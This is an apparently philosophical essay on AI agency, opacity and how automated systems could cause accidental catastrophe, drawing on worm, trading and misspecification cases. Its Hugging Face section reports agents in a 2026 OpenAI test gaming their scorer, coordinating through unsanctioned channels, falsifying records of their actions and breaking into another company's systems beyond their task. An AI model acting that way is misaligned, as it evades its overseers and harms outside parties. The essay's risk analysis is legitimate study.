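Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the responsibility of the people behind these systems. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* also warns against hiding that responsibility, but argues that machines can have agency. People remain responsible for what their systems do, much as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring. If they assume that machines cannot have agency, they will not notice when they are giving up their own.

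Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions. Goal-directedness, efficacy and planning closely match items on the list above, with efficacy taking the place of directness of impact. The other two are autonomy, which at its lowest level means starting to act without a prompt, and intentionality, which means acting for reasons. Dung suggests that a system would act for reasons if it had beliefs and could reflect on its reasons and revise them. He assumes, controversially, that this would not require consciousness. One system may score higher on planning and another on efficacy, so there may be no answer to which has more agency overall.

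Dung counts a system as having a goal in the minimal sense if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. It helps to think of a chess program as trying to capture the queen, but not to think of a pocket calculator as trying to add correctly, because the calculator doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state. A more demanding kind of goal-directedness requires the system to represent possible outcomes and choose the action with the highest expected value. Other systems learn which actions tend to work in which situations without representing the results, so they might keep repeating an action after its result had become disastrous.

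The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence. He argues that engineers have separated the ability to complete a task from the need to be intelligent to do it. If he is right, a machine's lack of intelligence does not protect us from what it does.

Chai and Railton connect agency and intelligence more closely. They grant some agency to a sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef, and to a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. But they also think a system can learn by acting, and so become more intelligent. This complicates the accident claim, because a system that is limited when people first deploy it may not stay limited.

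### A thermostat, a trading program and a software agent

The table applies these ideas to three machines. The entries are rough, since trading programs and software agents vary a great deal.

| | Thermostat | Trading program | Software agent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom over method | None | Some, within a strategy | Wide |
| Directness of impact | Direct, on one heating system | Direct, on a market | Direct, through the tools it can use |
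| Goal-directedness | Minimal | High | High |
| Planning | None | Varies with the strategy | Many connected steps |
| Starts without a prompt | Yes | Yes, while it is running | Often no, but it continues alone |
| Acts for reasons | No | No | Disputed |
| Main sources of opacity | Almost none | Speed, secrecy and sometimes scale | Scale, speed and secrecy |

Like the motion-sensitive light switch that Chai and Railton place near the bottom of their range, a thermostat has a fixed set of responses. It arguably passes Dung's test for a minimal goal, because anyone who knows the setting can predict that the heating will come on when somebody opens a window. The owner can also work out why the heating came on.

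A trading program can be opaque in several ways at once. Engineers who wrote its rules by hand may understand it completely and still be unable to read its orders as fast as it places them. The firm may hide the code from its rivals, and some of the firm's own directors may be unable to read it. If the program instead learned its strategy from data, even the engineers may be unable to explain that strategy.

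According to Dung, a large language model that produces only text lacks even minimal efficacy, and ChatGPT lacks minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt. The judgement about efficacy changes when a software agent can use tools. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code, whereas an agent can cause harm directly by hacking a website. The index also predicts that users will trust agents more as tasks become longer and more complex, even with limited human oversight.

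*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) reports that even the engineers behind models such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek acknowledge limits to their understanding of how the models reach decisions. Some models write out their reasoning before they act. A supervisor can read this text, but it may not match the computation that produced the action.

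Agency affects how many different things a system might do with the power people have given it, and how hard those actions are to anticipate. A high agency score does not make a system dangerous. A thermostat controlling a reactor's cooling could do more damage than a software agent that can edit only one spreadsheet.

People may also fail to notice that they are dealing with an agent. Crook argues in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* that people recognise agents by signs such as a body and self-propelled movement. Many AI systems have neither but still pursue an objective effectively. A runner who would change her route to avoid a growling dog may not be on her guard against a system that recommends videos, although its developers have trained it to maximise the time she spends watching.

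Crook calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as if it were maximising a measure that depends on the person acting against their own considered goals, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. He argues that this combination of effective goal pursuit and missing warning signs helps to explain digital addiction. The example supports the idea that people can overlook an agent, but it is weaker support for the opacity premise, because the unsuspecting people are the viewers, while the developers know what objective they chose.

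### When people supply the plans

Agency might also belong to people and machines together. One argument for this view is that, of Carlsmith's three conditions, only advanced capability has to lie in the machine. People could supply the planning and the strategic awareness.

The argument is a variation on Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that maximises paperclip production by turning all available matter, including people, into paperclips. In this version, the machine is extremely good at optimising production but has no strategy of its own. A person who wants power works out the plan, guides the machine wherever it needs strategic judgement and protects it from interference. As a result, humanity is permanently disempowered or goes extinct, except possibly for that person. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a real precedent on a much smaller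 scale. It was sophisticated and destructive, but people did all the strategic planning.

Whether the agency lies in the person or the machine has practical consequences, even if the two together meet all three of Carlsmith's conditions and the scenario only shifts agency from one to the other. Governments have laws and institutions for restraining people, coordination between people and machines leaves traces that others might detect, and one person can direct only so many systems at once.

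That is a reasonable reply, and the argument makes a good case that a machine with little agency of its own could take part in a catastrophe. But the scenario depends on a person who intends harm, which makes it misuse in Vold and Harris's terms. Even if that person did not want everyone to die, they deliberately started the harmful process and defended it against anyone who tried to stop it. The scenario therefore does not support the accident premise.

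A case of joint agency without malice would be more relevant. Some philosophers count companies and states as agents. If a company's employees approved a program's decisions faster than they could read them, the company might do something that none of them had chosen. Such approvals would be little safer than letting the program act alone.

### Whether the danger requires opacity

Suppose a state builds a bomb powerful enough to kill everyone, connects it to a sensor and publishes the exact reading that will set it off. It also makes the bomb impossible to disarm, like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. Nobody can stop the machine, even though everyone understands it. In the notation above, u is zero but r has no finite value. The no-remedy premise can therefore hold without opacity.

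An earthquake could produce the reading that sets off the bomb. Such an explosion would be an accident even though the state meant the bomb to go off at that reading, because nobody intended an earthquake to trigger it. The accident wouldn't require the machine to be opaque to its designers. They might have understood how it worked and accepted the risk that an earthquake could trigger it, without knowing when one would happen. Similarly, a driver can know that brakes sometimes fail and still crash by accident.

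The argument for accidental extinction can therefore hold without its opacity premise, at least in a hypothetical case. But that case is odd because the state understood the danger and still made the bomb impossible to disarm. People usually correct lethal faults they understand, so a plausible accident is much more likely to involve a fault they missed or misunderstood.

### Whether opacity is a danger in itself

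Most opaque systems are harmless. A chess program may make moves that its developers cannot explain, but the worst result is a lost game. Humphreys regards opacity as a normal feature of computational science, and says scientists accept it because simulations let them apply theories to many more situations. In these cases u may be very large, but there is no irreversible harm to prevent.

The Crooked Timber post points out that human minds are often opaque to each other in the same sense as machines, and sometimes to themselves. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity Governing Intelligence Beyond Understanding* makes a similar point about institutions, which were obscure and biased long before AI. It argues that automation still makes a difference because people can question a flawed human judgement, appeal against it and perhaps overturn it, which is much harder with an algorithm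 that processes millions of decisions a day. The added difficulty comes from scale, speed and weaker means of redress, and would be less serious in an equally obscure system that made one decision a week.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane apply this kind of scepticism to existential risk. They argue that today's models are opaque mainly because neural networks are complex, and that this opacity does not prove conscious intelligence or an autonomous strategy. Treating it as an existential threat is, they write, "more an interpretation than an empirical demonstration".

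Not knowing how a system works is no evidence that it has a hidden plan. This objection is stronger against arguments about scheming machines than against the claim that a machine could cause extinction by accident, which requires only that a system controlling something lethal goes wrong. Opacity isn't evidence that a system will go wrong either, but it makes that harder to rule out.

People can also have good evidence that something is safe without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, because they had seen how patients responded to it. AI developers can test an opaque system in the same way. But the results are much less reassuring if the system will later face conditions the tests did not cover, and nobody can run trials to measure how often a worldwide disaster occurs.

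### What opacity contributes to the argument

Opacity barely supports the power premise. People may even be less willing to connect a weapon to a system they cannot understand, although a long record of good performance might overcome their reluctance. Opacity somewhat supports the accident premise, because testers who cannot see how a system works are more likely to miss a fault.

Opacity mainly supports the no-remedy premise, because people may notice the harm too late or correct the wrong thing. But they don't always need to understand a machine to stop it, since an operator can cut off the electricity without knowing why the machine is misbehaving. Failing to notice the misbehavior is therefore more dangerous than failing to understand its cause, unless the damage continues after the machine stops and people need to understand the cause to repair it.

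If the system already has lethal power and an accident has begun, the contribution of opacity to the no-remedy premise is

P(no remedy | the system is opaque) − P(no remedy | people understand it).

This difference is zero for the bomb with the published trigger, because nobody could stop it in either case. It is also close to zero for an opaque program that someone can see doing damage and can safely switch off. It is largest when people can prevent the disaster and would do so if they understood the fault in time.

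## How automated systems do what nobody intended

An opaque system in control of something lethal might run for years without hurting anyone. The accident premise is that it will set off or sustain the lethal process although nobody intended it to. In some scenarios, a broken part would be enough to cause this. Less obviously, a system that works exactly as its developers built it, and that nobody has sabotaged, can still do something that no designer, operator or user wanted, in at least four ways.

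### A goal stated wrongly

People often can't measure what they want, so they give a machine a measurable goal instead. The machine may then find a way to score well without producing what people wanted.

The genetic algorithm that produced a makeshift radio, described earlier, is a useful example because it was so simple. Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, takes the example from a paper by Bird and Layzell to show that narrow AI already has unintended consequences. In each cycle, the algorithm tests a batch of designs, scores them, discards the worst and makes altered copies of the best for the next cycle. The researchers wanted a circuit that generated a repeating signal, but any design that output the right kind of signal could score well. Computers near the circuit board were giving off such a signal, so a design that picked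 it up could score well and avoid being discarded without generating a signal itself.

Write S(x) for the score of a design x, and V(x) for its value to the people who asked for it. The algorithm looks for a design with a high S(x). It can be relied on to deliver a high V(x) only if

S(x) is high ⟹ V(x) is high

for every design x that the search can reach. The radio was an exception. A more capable system can reach more designs, so its developers have more exceptions to rule out, but a system does not have to be clever to find one. The genetic algorithm had no concept of a radio and arrived at it by trial and error.

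### Conditions outside its training

A system that learns from examples learns a rule that works on those examples. Usually many rules fit them equally well and differ only in cases the training left out. Developers may therefore test a system thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and discover which rule it learned only when conditions change.

The radio would presumably have failed in this way too if someone had installed it in a building with no computers nearby, because it would have had no signal to pick up. In the laboratory, passing on a signal gave the same result as generating one, so no test there could have revealed the problem unless somebody thought to switch off the computers. Such failures are a particular worry with systems that have to act in rare emergencies, because developers have few real emergencies to train them on.

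### Side effects the goal does not mention

A system can also achieve what people asked for and do damage along the way. Krakovna's example is a self-driving car that is told to get its passenger to the airport as fast as possible and does so, but attaches no value to speed limits or pedestrians. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that an optimiser is likely to push important variables to extreme values when its goal leaves them out.

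A small calculation shows why leaving something out is so much worse than undervaluing it. Suppose the car has to cover a distance d at speed v, and the danger to other people grows with the square of the speed. A sensible goal would be to minimise

d/v + c × v²,

where c is the weight the designers give to danger. The best speed is then v = (d/2c)^(1/3). If the designers set c at an eighth of its proper value, the car drives twice as fast as it should. If they forget about danger altogether, c is zero and the car goes as fast as its engine allows.

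### Several systems at once

Harm can come from a combination of systems even if each one does what its users want. In the 2010 flash crash, for instance, trading programs from many companies together drove down US share prices. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a slower, fictional example. Scientists release an algorithm that predicts things about people from public data, and employers use it to avoid hiring anyone likely to be arrested. Innocent applicants who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them turn to theft. Police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and it points them towards the unemployed. The resulting arrests are added to the data, which makes the same people look even riskier to employers.

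The employers wanted reliable staff and the police wanted to catch thieves, but neither wanted to create a group of people who could never get a job. Yampolskiy had earlier classified AI risks by whether they arose intentionally, by mistake or from a system's environment. *TASRA* objects that this assumes a system's creators have a single intention, which may not be true when several systems with different objectives are involved.

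### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which tests AI models. Three investigators working for METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out other methods. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

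Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI said in its August technical report that 198 of the 898 tasks it used had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 found an unsanctioned way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

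METR concluded that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But in their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would also check the record of each attempt and reject flags obtained by the wrong method. Hundreds of them broke into another company to find out about this check. OpenAI had never set one up, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

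OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for ready-made solutions. METR's figures are consistent with both motives. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. An AI model did this sorting and METR did not have time to check it closely, so the exact split is uncertain, but agents with either motive were trying to get a better score.

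Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. But METR found that the agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in anyway. Some of their reasoning referred to helping the other agents.

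### How people found out and how it ended

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In May, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought down a shared software service, and an investigation found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, but the leaders responsible for incidents had not grasped how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

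The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated the test again, and on 20 July it found that its agents had held some of the login credentials that Hugging Face had identified as stolen. It disclosed its role the next day.

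By then the attack was over. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents had stopped running at the same moment, including all those METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR could not establish why, though it suspects some outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July. OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model.

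### From a cheated test to a lethal accident

All four mechanisms played a part. The score was a poor substitute for the skill OpenAI wanted to measure, since an agent could raise it by deceiving the scorer. OpenAI says the message board took the models outside the conditions they usually met in training, where agents cooperated through an official tool. The software service failed on 4 July as a side effect of heavy use. Interaction between the agents mattered most. METR believes that together they reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the rest.

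The incident is strong evidence that systems well short of superintelligence can take serious, sustained action that nobody intended. These agents broke into the working systems of a real company even though they were wrong about how OpenAI would score them, made overconfident predictions about when their computers would restart, and sometimes got in each other's way. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

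Although the attack was planned, it was an accident in the sense used here, because no designer, operator or user wanted it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Whether a machine has a plan does affect how hard the machine is to stop.

A better objection is that OpenAI had told these agents to break into software, so the harm they did was close to their task. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that a system doing something unrelated, such as running a power station, would turn to hacking. The test conditions were also unusual. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. But OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a tendency a hundred times weaker could still lead to attacks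 if very large numbers of agents were running.

METR's account has limits. Its investigators had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse it. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, though METR says that version notes any removal important to its conclusions.

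We can infer little about extinction from this, because the agents controlled nothing lethal, and people shut them out and began repairs. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that research on badly specified goals and unfamiliar conditions can show particular ways that systems fail, but does not by itself establish a probability of extinction. We also can't apply the accident rate from software tests to weapons or laboratories. The factor that matters is P(accident | power), which would probably be lower for a system that could kill millions because people would be more careful with it. They might still not be careful enough, since OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment designed to contain them.

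The delay in detection is more worrying. A remedy works only if people understand the fault and respond before the harm becomes irreversible. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents might be responsible. The delay did not matter much in July because the harm could still be contained. If the harm had become irreversible within a week, OpenAI would have been too late, and preventing it would have depended on somebody else noticing in time.

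### Goals pursued to the extreme

A more ambitious argument that unintended harm leads to extinction generalises Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. They call this hypothesis the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it is true.

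They set out a representative argument for it in four steps:

1. Any attempt to specify what people value will be imperfect, because ideas such as happiness, or even being alive, are hard to define in terms a machine could use.
2. An imperfect goal gives a system reason to disrupt its surroundings, because it can take apart or alter almost anything to obtain resources.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people need their bodies and their environment to survive. People might also resist, which would give the system a reason to remove them first.
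4. Restrictions will not hold a sufficiently powerful system, because the world offers too many ways around them.

They illustrate the last step with a robot told to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade somebody outside to act for it, build a second robot that the order didn't cover, or rub out the chalk. It might also find a method nobody had foreseen.

The argument is plausible for a system of unlimited power, but the accident claim concerns systems that are nothing like that. Let x stand for how powerfully a system pursues a goal g, and let x*(g) be the level at which pursuing g would kill everyone. An actual system causes extinction by this route only if

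x ≥ x*(g).

The weak version is about what happens as x grows without limit. It doesn't give the value of x*(g) for any goal, and it would still be true if no real machine could ever reach that value. Kovarik and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish it from a quantitative version, which would estimate how much optimisation is needed and how this depends on the goal. Only a quantitative version could show that a limited system was dangerous.

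Some very small-scale evidence suggests that systems use worse methods when they pursue a goal harder. OpenAI found that the longer it let agents work on a task, the more likely they were to probe their surroundings and join the message board. But these agents were breaking the rules of a test, and nobody knows how to extrapolate from that to human extinction.

It may not be possible to make the argument quantitative. Kovarik and colleagues ask what a theoretical model would need to test it. The model would have to build up human concerns from simpler parts, let a system dismantle almost anything, include an outcome that represents extinction, and offer at least one way around restrictions. It would also have to be simple enough for experts to work out and prove the near-optimal strategy for each goal. The real world meets every condition except the last, while simple games and toy problems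 meet the last but lack some of the others. Experiments can't replace such a model, because they might require building the systems people are worried about. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to determine whether AI poses a risk of extinction.

The extreme-optimisation argument does little to support the accident claim. Its fourth step is the weakest, since a limited system may be unable to get past a restriction that would not stop a stronger one. The accident claim also doesn't need the argument. A system that already controls a lethal process might kill a great many people through one ordinary error, just as the car on its way to the airport can kill a pedestrian without taking the planet apart for resources. The amount of harm then depends on what people have connected the system to.

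### Unintended effects and unintended creations

In most of the cases so far, people built more or less the system they meant to build, and it did something they did not want. People could also build the wrong kind of system by accident, and that system might itself aim at harm. Kovarik and colleagues are describing this second kind of case when they call accident risk the unintentional development or deployment of an AI agent whose goals differ from those its designers intended.

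Suppose developers train a system to defend a country and reward it in simulations for enemy losses. They intend it to fight only when attacked, but if every simulation begins with an attack, they may produce a system that seeks casualties whenever it has the chance. The deaths that followed would result from that aim. The accident would have happened during training, when the developers gave the system the aim without realising.

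In two milder cases at OpenAI, the training process rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another gained unauthorised control of its computer to complete a task that its tools did not allow. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run behind the main model in the Hugging Face attack, it found that the model had probed forbidden systems more as training went on. The company had unintentionally been teaching the model to work around restrictions.

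The model was still not aiming at harm. METR found that agents often looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified passages. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not the people in charge. Training had produced a disposition nobody wanted, and the attack was one of its effects, so the incident falls somewhere between an unintended effect and an unintended creation.

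Unintended effects and systems that aim at harm both count as accidents here if no person wanted the outcome, but they cast doubt on different premises. Unintended effects are common and need little intelligence, but a system that is not trying to do harm has no particular reason to stop people from repairing the damage. Carlsmith raised this difficulty for accidents in general. A system that aims at harm might resist repair, which makes a remedy less likely. To resist effectively, though, it would need foresight and an understanding of people, and it would begin to resemble the power-seeking agent of the better-known argument.

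A system can be hard to stop even if it doesn't deliberately resist. When Hugging Face cut off the last agents, METR saw some of them record that they had lost access and wait for it to return, and one posted a notice so that the others wouldn't waste effort trying. But on 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the software service they shared.

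## When people cannot stop a system in time

The no-remedy premise is that people will fail to switch off a system and repair the damage, even when it does harm by accident and doesn't fight back. Wiener (1960) gave an early warning of this kind in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He described a "mechanical agency" that people cannot efficiently interfere with once they have started it, because it acts so fast and irrevocably that it finishes before they have the data to intervene. He concluded that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

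### Fast, irrevocable and over too soon

A machine can meet part of this description and still be harmless. A printer that prints a thousand wrong letters in a minute is fast, but someone can throw the letters away. A machine that slowly drains a lake may do irreversible damage, but people can see the water level falling and stop the machine.

In the notation used earlier, Wiener's warning concerns machines for which the time people need to understand a fault, u, and respond to it, r, is longer than the time h before the harm becomes irreversible:

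u + r > h.

If people can undo the harm afterwards, h has no finite value, and the system's speed alone does not prevent them from recovering. But h can be much shorter than the time the harm takes to kill people. An escaped virus might be containable for only days, even if it needs months to spread around the world. In a nuclear alert, leaders may have only minutes to decide.

To stop a machine in time, people need information about it as well as the means to stop it. Wiener compared the lack of information to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because his body gives him no information about its position. Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But if understanding it takes longer than the machine takes to do its task, their criticism may be "ineffective until long after it is relevant".

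People can fail to stop a process in time even when it is not quick by ordinary standards. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production. The owner's information about sales lags behind the factory's output, and he goes bankrupt with a stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

### The arithmetic of spread

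A process that copies itself can leave people very little time. If there are N₀ copies at the start and the number doubles every d, then after time t there are

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d).

Each further delay of length d doubles the number of copies that people have to deal with. If the harm becomes irreversible at K copies, then

h = d × log₂(K/N₀).

People are unlikely to notice the first few copies. If they notice only when the number reaches a fraction f of K, the time they have left is

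d × log₂(1/f).

At 1 per cent of K, between six and seven doublings remain. If the number doubles daily, people have nearly a week to respond, but if it doubles every 8.5 seconds, they have 56 seconds. Monitoring that detected the problem at a tenth of that size would add a little over three days in the first case and 28 seconds in the second. Better detection therefore helps much less against a fast process, unless the response is automatic.

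The SQL Slammer computer worm began to spread on 25 January 2003. Each infected computer sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses, and any vulnerable machine that received one began doing the same. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, and that the worm reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within 10 minutes. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses within half an hour, which they considered an undercount.

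Starting from one machine, the formula gives about 130 infected machines after one minute, 18,000 after two and 2.4 million after three. The last figure is far too high, because the worm began to run out of new targets. If V is the number of vulnerable machines, a better model is

dN/dt = (ln 2/d) × N × (1 − N/V).

The final factor falls towards zero as the worm infects more of its targets. With V at 75,000, this model reaches 90 per cent infection after about 2 minutes 45 seconds. The real worm probably took longer because its own traffic clogged the network. After about three minutes, it reached its full scanning rate of more than 55 million addresses per second, and then its growth slowed.

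Many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which was quick for people but more than 400 times the worm's doubling time. Even the earliest blocking began long after nearly all the vulnerable machines were infected. The Code Red worm of 2001 doubled about every 37 minutes. At that rate it would have needed at least 11 hours to grow from one machine to the 359,000 it infected, so a response within an hour could have made a large difference if anyone had noticed the worm early.

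Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar but more general race between the capabilities of AI systems and people's combined capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control is inadequate. The narrower comparison between a doubling time and a response time is easier to test because both can be measured in seconds.

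### Why Slammer did little lasting damage

Slammer could infect only computers running certain Microsoft database software without a security update. Microsoft's *Buffer Overruns in SQL Server 2000 Resolution Service Could Enable Code Execution* (2002) had provided that update six months before the worm spread. The worm's growth also slowed because its copies competed with one another for bandwidth.

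Restarting a computer removed Slammer, although an unprotected machine would probably catch it again soon, according to a bulletin passed on by AusCERT, an Australian computer security organisation. The worm did nothing except spread, but its traffic caused cancelled flights and cash-machine failures, and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. People were too slow to stop the worm, but this mattered less because they could repair the computers hours or days later.

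If Slammer had erased each computer's files on arrival, many owners would have lost data permanently before anyone could respond. According to *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003), a worm that stopped scanning once it had infected its targets could have stayed dormant on more than 75,000 machines. People might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found some of the infected machines.

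Any process that spreads by copying will eventually run out of something it needs, but this protects people only if it happens before the harm becomes irreversible. The Slammer worm is evidence about how fast such a process can spread, but not about accidents, because somebody wrote it to spread.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, when US share prices were already falling, a fund manager's program was selling E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It had sold about 35,000 of an intended 75,000 by 2.45 p.m., according to the regulators' report quoted by Mother Jones (2010). Other investors were selling too, and there were far too few buyers. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

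At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange stopped trading in E-Mini contracts for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) notes that the pause began exactly when the E-Mini reached its low for the day. Prices stabilised when trading resumed.

The pause did not stop the selling program, which went on selling into a rising market until 2.51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The safeguard appears to have ended the fall by giving buyers time to return.

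CME Group (2010) says the pause led to the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but slides from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) also show the rebound starting with the pause. Nobody can know whether prices would have recovered without it. The pause did not return the market to normal, either. According to FIA, a futures industry body, regulators' staff told a meeting that afterwards far fewer orders were waiting to trade than before.

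The accident at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, lasted longer. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) presents the SEC's findings. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once activated the old program, so when orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old program started running.

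That program had originally stopped sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved the counter this depended on and did not retest the program, so it now kept trading without a limit. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million, which the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) says pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy.

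Knight's staff could have caught the fault before trading opened. The firm's computers sent 97 emails mentioning an error with the old program, but staff did not generally read messages of that kind. When the market opened, senior staff saw the positions growing, but the system kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. Before Knight stopped the orders, the technicians removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old program on those servers too.

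### Pauses that need no understanding

CME's safeguard could act within seconds because nobody had to work out what was wrong first. Knight's technicians had to diagnose the fault, and their mistaken diagnosis led them to make the problem worse.

Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, enforcing the $2 million limit automatically would have stopped the program in about a second.

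An automatic pause still depends on engineers understanding the danger in advance. They have to decide what to measure and where to set the limit, and they may choose badly. On 6 May 2010, none of the market-wide circuit breakers were triggered, according to the regulators' report quoted by Benzinga, a financial news site. Two weeks later Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told Congress that the agency was working with exchanges on pauses for individual shares. Knight had a control that blocked orders too far from the market price, but it did not apply to the 212 orders behind the accident because they had arrived before the market opened.

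A pause also has to be long enough. Members of an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but warned that it might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. It also helps if doing nothing is safe and something will push the system back towards normal. A market can stand still while buyers look for bargains, but an aircraft has to keep flying while its crew look for a fault.

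Moore and colleagues concluded from the Slammer worm that defences against fast worms have to be automatic, but such defences can also do harm. Slammer used a network port, a numbered channel for internet traffic, that few essential services needed, so blocking it caused little disruption. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking it might have done more damage than the worm. An automatic defence would have to compare these harms in seconds, or its designers would have to decide beforehand whether it should block such a port.

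### What an off switch leaves running

An off switch stops a machine from acting further, but it does not undo what the machine has already done. When Knight Capital stopped its trading orders, it still held the positions that would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. If an automated laboratory had released a contagious pathogen, cutting the laboratory's power would not stop the pathogen from spreading.

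An off switch may also fail to reach every copy of a system. Restarting an unprotected server could remove Slammer, but another infected machine could then reinfect it. People had to update or isolate the vulnerable machines to end the spread. In the Hugging Face incident, material left behind by earlier agents helped other agents regain control of a shared service.

People also have to know which machine to turn off. OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents attacking Hugging Face might be its own. At Knight, the unwanted shares built up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

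Even when people know which machine to shut down, they may be unwilling to turn it off because they depend on the service. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence, distributed systems and the problem of detection among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

Suppose that switching off a service would cost C lives, for instance because hospitals rely on it, and that leaving a dangerous fault alone would cost L lives. If p is the probability that the fault is dangerous, switching off saves lives on average when

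p × L > C.

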